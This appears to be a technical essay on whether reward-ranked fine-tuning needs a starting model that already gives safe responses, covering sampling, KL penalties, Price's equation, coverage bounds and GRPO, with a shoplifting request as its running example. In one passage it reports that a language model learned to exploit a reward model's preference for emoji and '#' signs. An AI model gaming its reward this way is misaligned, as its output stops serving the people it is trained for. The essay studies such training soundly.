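# Whether a base model must already produce some safe responses for reward-ranked fine-tuning to make it safe

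## How reward-ranked fine-tuning works and what it starts from

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) changes a language model's behaviour by training it on the best of its own responses. For each prompt, the trainer samples several responses from the model, scores them with a second model, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the first model to reproduce it. The cycle repeats with the slightly changed model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *RAFT* as a simpler and more stable alternative to reinforcement learning.

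Reward-ranked fine-tuning trains a model only on responses it has already produced, which seems to limit what the method can teach. Suppose someone asks a model how best to shoplift, and the trainer samples four responses. One explains how to defeat the security tags, another recommends the busiest hour of the day, and a third suggests bringing a friend to distract the staff. The fourth points out that this would be theft and names a food bank. A reward model that penalises harmful help should score the fourth response highest, and training then makes responses like it more common. If the model had produced only the first three, one of them would still rank highest, and the trainer would have no safe response to train on.

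It seems that a model must already give some safe responses to unsafe prompts before reward-ranked fine-tuning can make it safe. Refusals, changes of subject and harmless answers all count as safe, as long as they give no harmful help.

### Sampling, scoring and training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce a response, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore yield different responses. For each unsafe prompt, the safe-response rate *p* is the probability that a single response is safe.

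The trainer can shift that probability without changing the model by adjusting the sampling temperature. A temperature of λ raises each token's probability to the power 1/λ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while lower temperatures shift probability from rare tokens to likely ones. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the rarer one to about 4%. A model whose refusals depend on an unlikely opening word will therefore refuse less often at low temperature. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range, with 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

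The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response a person preferred. If the preferred response scores $r_w$ and the other $r_l$, the predicted probability of that preference is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability across the labeled pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Dong and colleagues regard comparisons across different prompts as meaningless. Some methods replace the reward model with a judge that only labels each response safe or unsafe.

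Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that changes the model. Given a prompt and a response, it adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that response more probable. It works the same way regardless of who or what wrote the response. If reward-ranked fine-tuning can't teach a model certain responses, that limit comes from where the method gets its examples.

Many trainers also add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model (the initials stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). In RAFT the penalty is optional and enters through the score:

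$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the current model's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $p_0$ is the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a response that has become much more probable than it was at the start. It is largest for responses that the starting model almost never gives, and Dong and colleagues note that it keeps inhibiting any response that was impossible at the start. Lambert derives the same result for reinforcement learning with this penalty. The best attainable model multiplies each response's probability in the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales, so a response with zero probability in the reference model still has zero probability.

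### The RAFT loop

The aim of RAFT is to maximise the average reward over prompts. A model free to represent anything would do this by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Nobody can search every possible response, so a handful of samples stands in for the whole space. Each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts (2,048 in the language experiments).
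2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score all of them and keep the top one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, then go back to the first step.

The loop stops when the reward levels off, which took 10 to 12 rounds with K = 16 or 32 and about 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8.

Repeating the process matters because picking the best of K responses once yields a limited gain. Dong and colleagues show that the expected gain in reward over an ordinary sample is at most $\sqrt{(B^2/2)\log K}$, where B bounds the reward. Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the work but raises this limit by only 29%. After a round of training, however, the model's ordinary responses are better, and so is the best of its next K. In their training curve for K = 8, the model's reward rises toward its best-of-8 reward, which also rises and stays higher.

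Best-of-K sampling generates and scores responses as RAFT does, but returns the highest-scoring one to the user without changing the model. Most papers use "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" as another name for RAFT, although Lambert describes it as a single pass from a starting checkpoint. Expert iteration is an older, closely related method. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a slow tree search to find good moves and trained a fast network to imitate them.

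### Ranking and thresholding

RAFT, as originally defined, adds the highest-scoring response to each prompt to the training set, however low its score, so 2,048 prompts always give 2,048 examples. Other versions keep only responses that meet a threshold, which is natural when the reward has just two values, as with right or wrong answers to mathematics problems. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the original paper, describes RAFT itself as training only on positively rewarded samples. Its formal rule is to keep whatever has the highest reward. Read literally, that would keep an entire group of wrong answers, since they all tie, but the paper's prose makes it clear that wrong answers are discarded. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which trained models on their own solutions to mathematics and coding problems, also used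 a two-valued reward.

Ranking and thresholding behave alike on most prompts but differ when none of the samples is good. Ranking then trains the model on the least bad response, while thresholding uses nothing from that prompt until a sample passes. That can take a long time. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that on very hard problems the chance of accepting a sample falls close to zero, so the trainer needs many draws to get one usable response. Without the food bank response to the shop request, ranking would fine-tune the model on shoplifting advice if the reward model scored that advice highest, but thresholding with a reliable judge would not.

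A trainer can also pool the responses to all prompts and keep those with the highest scores. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, choosing the best response to each prompt keeps one per prompt, while choosing the top five from the pool keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Pooling would therefore tend to drop prompts with only poor responses, much as a threshold does. Dong and colleagues thought pooling used samples more efficiently, but they mainly ranked within each prompt because they doubted that scores were comparable across prompts.

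### Two meanings of "base model"

A base model, in the strict sense, is a language model that has only been trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with stray facts about governors, senators and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

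Papers on fine-tuning also use "base model" for whatever model their own method starts from. In the main results table of *RAFT*, the "Base Model" column lists LLaMA-7B-SFT for the RAFT run, although that model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues label the starting scores of two models "Base", but only Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base is a true base model. The other, LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions. "Starting model" is a clearer term for the checkpoint from which the loop begins, whether or not it has been fine-tuned before.

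The distinction decides what the 2023 experiment can show. Dong and colleagues worked with LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic researchers built to make assistants helpful and harmless. It has 112,000 training examples, each with a prompt, a response that people preferred and one that they rejected. Before any selection took place, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on all the preferred responses. They also trained a reward model on the comparisons. Only then did they start RAFT, on the 82,147 prompts short enough for their hardware, alongside a rival run with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method of the time. They tested everything on 4,608 held-out prompts:

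| Source of the responses | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT (the starting model) | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| The starting model after PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| The starting model after RAFT (K = 32, temperature 1.0) | 2.294 | 4.031 |
| Rejected responses in the dataset | 0.156 | – |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 1.873 | – |

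Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. RAFT beat PPO on both measures. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, seven human judges also favoured RAFT over one PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, and over another by 44 to 32, with 24 ties.

This was a good result for a simple method, and researchers still use RAFT. In mathematics, Xiong and colleagues found that it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base from 23.6% to 52.3%. That is close to PPO's 52.5% and four points below the 56.3% reached by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against the average of its group. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a controlled comparison of the same two families of methods.

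The main 2023 RAFT run provides little evidence on whether selection can make a raw model safe, because its starting model had already been trained to imitate the preferred responses to 112,000 prompts, including requests for harmful help. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced a little under half of the total rise in reward from raw LLaMA-7B to the RAFT model. SFT may also have taught the model to produce any safe responses that RAFT later selected.

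The experiment also measures safety only indirectly, because the reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and none of the reported metrics counts unsafe responses. The reward model agreed with the human label on 75.48% of validation pairs, so a safe response in a group may still not be selected. In an earlier version of the experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher rewards to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon used both often, until the team filtered them from the selected samples.

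A smaller experiment in the same paper starts from a raw model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, with no SFT on the dataset. RAFT on the model's own samples raised its mean reward from −1.23 to 0.210, and samples from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B raised it further, to 0.739. So RAFT can improve a base model using only the model's own highest-reward samples. But 0.210 is barely above the score of the dataset's rejected responses, on what appears to be the same scale, and again nobody counted how many responses were safe.

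The paper's appendix contains one real unsafe prompt, similar to the shop request above, with a reply from each of four versions of LLaMA-7B. The RAFT version discourages stealing and suggests a loan or a way to earn money. The PPO version suggests asking friends or family, or looking for a discount. The SFT version asks what the person needs and offers to help find a way to get it. The raw model's entire reply is "Why do you need them?" None of these replies gives harmful help, so even the raw model's counts as safe. But one reply to one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often the raw model responds safely.

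### Three questions in one

The claim that a base model must already produce some safe responses combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The weakest is that the starting model's samples must include at least some safe responses.

A stricter requirement would be that the base model already produces some safe responses to every unsafe prompt. The derivation of reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) treats each prompt separately, on the simplifying assumption that the model is powerful enough to reach the maximum reward on each one. Under that assumption, training on a safe reply about shoplifting would not make replies about poisons safer. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change its responses to others, and Dong and colleagues measured their gains on prompts that RAFT had not trained on.

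The safe responses may not have to occur under the plain prompt, which is the user's request with nothing added, because a trainer can sample under one prompt and train under another. *Beyond Human Data* sampled with worked examples placed before each problem, and Dong and colleagues suggest adding context in a similar way to get better responses. The four models in their shoplifting example did not reply to a plain prompt either, because the conversation already included an assistant turn asking whether the person was talking about breaking the law.

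## The case that safe responses must already occur

If every response a model can give to an unsafe prompt is harmful, reward-ranked fine-tuning has nothing safe to select. More samples wouldn't help, and neither would a better reward model, which can only score the text it receives.

The argument depends on selection changing only how often existing responses occur, which is close to a mathematical truth. It also depends on the rest of the training loop adding nothing new. Most of the disagreement is about this second premise, which is an assumption about what a neural network learns from its training examples.

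### Selection needs variation

Evolutionary biology has a general formula for what selection can do. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it for a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

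Here $w$ is an individual's fitness, which is its offspring's share of the next generation divided by its own share of the current one. The covariance, the selection term, is positive when individuals with more of the trait also have higher fitness. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The last term, which Gardner calls transmission, therefore covers every change that doesn't come from some individuals leaving more offspring than others.

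The equation carries over to a language model if the population consists of all the responses it might give to one prompt, each weighted by its probability. Let $z$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so that the average of $z$ is the safe-response rate $p$. A response's fitness is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. Price showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits fitness to the trait. A yes-or-no trait has variance $p(1-p)$, and the slope is the difference between the average fitness of safe and unsafe responses:

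$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) = (\bar{w}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{w}_{\text{unsafe}})\, p(1-p)$$

For example, suppose that 1% of responses are safe and the trainer keeps the best of eight. Selection then makes safe responses 7.7 times as common and unsafe ones 0.93 times as common. The slope is the difference between these, 6.8, and multiplying it by the variance of 0.0099 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points. If no responses are safe, the variance is zero, so the term is zero too. The reward model can't change this because it affects only the slope.

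It isn't enough for some of a model's responses to be safer than others, because the reward must also favour the safer ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) analyses models that retrain on their own samples, selected using a distorted reward. It proves that the true expected reward rises as long as the exponentials of the true and distorted rewards don't have a negative covariance. Otherwise, the true reward may oscillate and drift away from its maximum. Fine-tuning with a reward model that scores fluent, detailed answers above curt refusals could therefore remove the safe responses that a model already gives.

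Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses Price's equation to describe natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent as versions of one process. In a population, selection for better performance works through the covariance of traits, so it can't move the average in a direction in which individuals don't vary. Gradient descent, however, updates a single set of weights instead of a population, and Frank's formula replaces the covariance with a measure of the parameter space's geometry.

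This argument has a gap, because supervised fine-tuning on eight harmful responses still changes the weights, even though the responses don't differ in safety. The changed model might then produce something that none of the eight contained. GRPO, by contrast, gets no learning signal from a group whose scores are all equal. In Price's terms, the offspring of a kept response are whatever the model writes after training on it, and any difference between the two counts as transmission. If the model copied the kept responses faithfully, transmission would be zero and a safe-response rate of zero would stay at zero. Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and doesn't predict the size of either term. It can therefore be used to work out what selection can do, but experiments are needed to find out what a network adds through transmission.

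### The chance of finding a safe response

If one response is safe with probability $p$, then $K$ independent responses are all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of getting at least one safe response is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

| Safe-response rate | K = 8 | K = 32 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.32% | 1.0% |

When $Kp$ is small, the chance of getting at least one safe response is close to $Kp$, so quadrupling the number of samples nearly quadruples that chance. Raising it to 95% takes about $3/p$ samples, which is 300 if 1% of responses are safe and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

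By the same arithmetic, a model that gives no safe response in 100 samples could still give one up to about 3% of the time. A claim that a model never refuses usually means that nobody has seen it refuse in some number of attempts, and how high its true refusal rate could be depends on that number.

### Repeating the selection

At a rate of 1% and with K = 8, more than nine prompts in ten yield no safe response in the first round. RAFT can still succeed because each round starts from the model that the previous one produced. An idealised version makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, that every prompt has the same safe-response rate, and that training reproduces the kept responses perfectly. The share of safe responses among those kept then becomes the model's new rate:

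$$p' = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With K = 8, the rate develops as follows:

| Round | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.01% | Starting at 0.0001% | Starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.08% | 0.0008% | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.64% | 0.0064% | 0 |
| 3 | 99% | 5.0% | 0.051% | 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 34% | 0.41% | 0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% | 3.2% | 0 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 23% | 0 |
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 88% | 0 |
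| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 |

With $K$ samples per prompt in each round, the unsafe share after $t$ rounds is $(1-p_0)^{K^t}$, where $p_0$ is the starting rate of safe responses. If $K$ is eight, a starting rate of one in a million reaches nearly 100% in eight rounds. Three rounds give the same result as choosing once from 512 samples of the starting model, but need only 24 samples per prompt. Under this formula, the safe rate fails to rise only if it starts at zero.

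Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general version. They had image generators in mind, where a user picks one of several pictures and the picks end up in the next model's training data. In their version, the user chooses among $K$ samples with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a sample's reward, so the best sample doesn't always win. The average of $e^{r}$ still rises in every round, by at least

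$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward level within the starting model's reach. Without variance, this guaranteed gain disappears, as in Price's equation. One round also multiplies the probability of any response by less than $K$. With K = 8, a response that begins at one in a million therefore needs at least seven rounds to reach 50%.

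If the starting model gives responses at the level $r_*$ with some positive probability, the process converges to those responses, keeping their original relative proportions. A model that gives some safe responses will therefore converge to them if the reward ranks them highest. But if a model answers a request for shoplifting advice only with tips, training converges on the tips the reward ranks highest, even if they are only slightly less useful to a shoplifter. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns the selected one exactly, so it excludes any new behaviour that imperfect copying might produce. Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with simple synthetic data and small images, which don't test safety.

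The recursion also assumes unlimited samples. Suppose a trainer draws eight responses to each of 10,000 unsafe prompts, and the model responds safely one time in a million. The expected number of safe responses among the 80,000 samples is 0.08, and there is a 92% chance of getting none. The recursion would still amplify that fraction, but actual fine-tuning needs at least one safe response to train on. If the safe-response rate were 1%, the same batch would include safe responses to about 770 prompts, and at 0.01% it would include them for about eight. At one in a million, the trainer would need around 375,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one safe response.

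If the batch contains no safe response, the next round may start from a worse position. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest such case, a model that fits the probability of a rare yes-or-no event from a limited dataset. When the dataset has fewer examples than one divided by the event's probability, the event has a substantial chance of never appearing in it. If it doesn't appear, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Similarly, if a trainer fitted the model perfectly to a batch with no safe responses, the model would be in the last column of the table, where the probability of a safe response stays at zero in every later round. A neural network doesn't fit its data so literally, but training it only on unsafe responses doesn't directly make safe ones more likely.

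If a safe response does appear, it is one example among 10,000, and if each prompt is treated separately, it would help only with the prompt that produced it. The argument is therefore strongest when safe responses are rare and training on one prompt doesn't affect responses to others.

### What the KL penalty rules out

Limited sampling affects what a trainer can find. The KL penalty changes the goal itself. For each prompt, the trainer now wants the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

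$$J(\pi) = \operatorname{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best attainable distribution has a short derivation, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective makes the starting model's terms cancel:

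$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. A response with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, which represents what was plausible before any feedback. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Evidence rescales prior probabilities, so no amount of it can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

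Korbak and colleagues also consider absolute rules, such as never using a curse word. Their target is the starting model's distribution with text that breaks the rule removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. If the rule were never to give harmful help, the target would be the starting model's own safe responses, each with its probability divided by their total probability, $p$. If the model had no safe responses, $p$ would be zero, so the division would be undefined and the target would not exist.

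Choosing a target distribution can be treated as a separate problem from reaching it, and the distinction matters when safe responses are rare. Suppose a safe response earns a reward of 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1. The optimal distribution then multiplies the odds of a safe response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model responds safely 0.01% of the time, the optimal model does so 69% of the time. But a trainer who draws eight samples per prompt may see very few of the safe responses needed to reach that target.

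KL divergence isn't symmetric. Dong and colleagues chose this direction for RAFT's KL penalty, rather than the reverse or a symmetric alternative, because it discourages responses that the starting model rarely or never gives. But the penalty is optional, so it doesn't by itself show that reward-ranked fine-tuning always needs a starting model that already gives some safe responses.

A training loop without an explicit KL penalty can still behave as if it had one. Ferbach and colleagues show that, as the number of samples grows without limit, $t$ rounds of their selection process lead to the same distribution as the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1/t, so the implied penalty weakens with each round. The result is still the starting distribution multiplied by a function of the reward, so any response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

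### Coverage

These calculations leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could find rare responses without so many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, address this in general terms. Their "base model" is any starting model, fine-tuned or not. They measure how well it covers good responses with the coverage coefficient:

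$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is the largest factor by which the KL-regularised optimum raises the probability of any response $y$ to any prompt $x$. Informally, it is the number of responses that someone must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance. For the two-valued reward above, with β = 0.1 and the same rate for every prompt, the values are:

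| Safe-response rate at the start | Safe-response rate at the optimum | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 69% | 6,900 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 21,600 |

At first, the coefficient is close to one divided by the base model's safe-response rate. It can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, which is about 22,000 in this example. This ceiling keeps the coefficient low in the last row, but only because the penalty is too strong for the optimum to be safe. Halving β would raise the optimum's safe-response rate in that row to 99.8% and the coefficient to almost a million.

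Dong and colleagues had used a similar ratio to argue against training on a fixed dataset. For such training to match the best possible model, the dataset must contain every response that model might produce, and not much less often than the model would produce it. This is hard to guarantee because there are so many possible responses, so they sample new responses from the model being trained. That model must then meet the same coverage requirement.

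Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework needs a number of sampling calls at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{ C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \right\}$$

The framework gives the algorithm access to the model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns a response with a list of numerical features. The result holds even for a strong oracle, which can also sample from any modified version of the model that the algorithm proposes. Each version must be a linear softmax policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of the features, then rescales them. Only the weights can change, while the features stay fixed, much like fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues also assume that the optimal model belongs to this family.

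In the proof, only one of many responses has a high reward, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can propose modified models until one favours that response, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise, it must sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ samples. The full theorem exempts algorithms that check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, but language has far too many possible responses for that. The theorem's bound also has a lower ceiling than the short formula. With a reward range of 1, the required number of calls stops growing at around $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is about 150 when β is 0.1. This limit rises as β falls, so the theorem can require the most calls when the penalty is weak.

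An algorithm can be data-efficient without good coverage, where Foster and colleagues measure data efficiency by the number of responses that need a reward score. XPO, an earlier algorithm, selects informative responses, so the number of scores it needs depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, and doesn't grow when coverage is poor. But nobody has shown that XPO's optimisation step can run in a reasonable time, so an algorithm might need few reward scores but a vast amount of computation to find the responses worth scoring. RAFT can't use extra computation to reduce the number of scores, because it scores every response it draws. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient, so within their framework good coverage is also enough for efficiency in both data and computation.

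This is strong support for the claim that rare responses are expensive to find, but the proof considers a worst case that differs from safety training. It uses one prompt and one hidden response. Safe responses to an unsafe prompt can take countless forms, and many of them resemble refusals of other requests. The oracle also returns only the model's own samples, so the theorem doesn't apply to a trainer who takes safe responses from elsewhere. (Researchers have used a similar framework to study models that improve themselves without outside feedback.)

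Chen and colleagues' coverage profile measures how often a response from a desired model would be at least $N$ times less likely under the starting model. It suits a limited sampling budget better than the coverage coefficient, which reflects the single worst response to any prompt. They prove that choosing the best of $N$ samples works if and only if the profile is good. They say researchers understand the role of coverage in GRPO less well, but believe some form of it is necessary.

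If the desired model gives only the starting model's safe responses, the coverage profile is the share of prompts whose safe-response rate is at most $1/N$. The average safe-response rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model responds safely 20% of the time to 90% of unsafe prompts and 0.01% of the time to the other 10%. Its average rate is 18%. With 32 samples per prompt, a trainer would find a safe response for 99.9% of the first group but only 0.3% of the second. If every prompt had a rate of 18%, the trainer would find one for 99.8% of all prompts.

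### Rare is different from impossible

A safe-response rate of exactly zero is unusual in practice. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite response. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can therefore make a response common without making any new response possible in principle. Sampling settings can still produce exact zeros, since some programs discard the least likely tokens before picking one.

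The proofs about zero probability hardly ever apply literally to a language model, but a response can still be too rare to find. Wu and colleagues call many correct responses effectively invisible, because a search with $n$ samples will rarely find one whose probability is far below $1/n$.

They also measured how often reinforcement learning makes a model produce such responses. For each question in a set of reasoning tests, they checked whether a model could produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts (up to 8,192 for mathematics questions), before and after training. Across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions a model could solve after training were ones it could not solve before. One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 new questions but no longer solved 175 others.

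The models became much more reliable on questions they could already sometimes answer correctly. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL raised the share of correct first attempts from 12% to 96%, although both it and its starting model solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. We would expect this if training mostly made existing successes more common. A comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same starting model and dataset for both methods, also fits this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six mathematics tests, while the reinforcement learning method DAPO reduced it on four. On one of those four, Minerva, DAPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt per question (41% against 36%) but lower with 256 attempts (55% against 67%).

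None of these tests involved unsafe prompts, and a correct proof may be much harder to produce by chance than a refusal. The gains are also hard to interpret because a question counts as new if the starting model failed every attempt, and a model that fails 8,192 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.04%. Some of the apparent discoveries may therefore have been rare successes that training made common.

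Whether reward-ranked fine-tuning finds any safe responses depends on how often the model produces them and how many responses are sampled in total. Dong and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt (K = 32), which gave 65,536 responses per round for 10 to 12 rounds, or at most about 786,000. If every prompt had been unsafe and the safe-response rate had stayed at one in 100,000, twelve rounds would have produced about eight safe responses. At a rate of one in ten million, they would have had a 92% chance of finding none.

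## What training does when every sampled response is unsafe

If none of the K responses to a prompt is safe, the effect of training depends on the algorithm. One algorithm trains the model on a harmful response, another skips the prompt, and another makes all K responses less likely.

In this version of the shoplifting example, all four responses are unsafe, and the reward model gives lower scores to more harmful ones. Instructions for defeating the security tags score −0.9. A plan for a friend to distract the staff scores −0.8, and a tip about the busiest hour scores −0.6. The last response only tells the person to stay calm and act like any other customer. It gets the highest score, −0.3, but still helps someone steal.

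The common algorithms change the model in nearly the same way. For each response $y_i$, they compute the change in weights that would make it more probable, multiply that change by a number $w_i$, and add up the results:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A positive $w_i$ makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. For the four shoplifting responses, the numbers are:

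| Algorithm | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT with ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RAFT with a safety threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO with safe/unsafe labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO with the graded scores | −1.09 | −0.65 | +0.22 | +1.53 |
| Policy gradient without a baseline | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Nearly all the experiments on groups where every sampled response fails use mathematics problems, with a wrong answer standing in for an unsafe response. They are good evidence about what the algorithms do, but weaker evidence about whether a model ends up safe.

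### Keeping the least harmful response, or none

With ranking, RAFT fine-tunes the model on the advice to stay calm. The score only decides which response to keep, so a kept response that scored −0.3 counts as much in fine-tuning as a kept refusal that scored +0.9.

The model's average score on this prompt would probably rise from −0.65 towards −0.3. That would be some improvement, since vague advice does less harm than instructions for defeating security tags, but the safe-response rate could stay the same throughout.

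Ranking may also make later rounds less likely to sample a safe response. In their mathematics experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that training only on the best responses quickly lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its samples became less varied and GRPO overtook it. If entropy also fell while the kept responses were unsafe, each round would sample from a narrower range of harmful answers.

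A reward threshold avoids training on harmful responses by dropping any prompt whose sampled responses are all unsafe. The training set then leans towards prompts the model already handles well, a bias that *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* describes for mathematics problems. Suppose a model responds safely 20% of the time to half of its unsafe prompts and 1% of the time to the other half. If the trainer samples equally from both halves and keeps every safe response, about 95% of the kept responses come from the first half. The dropped prompts return in the next round, but the model's responses to them can only improve if training on the other prompts changes those responses too.

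### Why equal scores give GRPO no signal

GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, each response gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The four graded scores average −0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.229, which gives the advantages in the table. The advice to stay calm has a negative score but gets an advantage of +1.53 because the other three responses scored lower.

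If the judge labels all four responses unsafe, they all get the same reward, say −1. The average is then also −1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so each advantage would be zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero in this case. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero.

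Jiang and colleagues write the gradient of GRPO's objective for one prompt as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} I_i A_i \nabla_\theta \rho_i(\theta) \;-\; \beta\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. $I_i$ is 0 if GRPO's limit on large changes removes the response from the sum, and 1 otherwise. If all the advantages are zero, the sum is zero and only the KL penalty remains. That penalty pulls the model towards a reference model, usually the starting model. If training on other prompts has made the model more cautious in general, an all-unsafe group could pull it slightly back towards its old answers.

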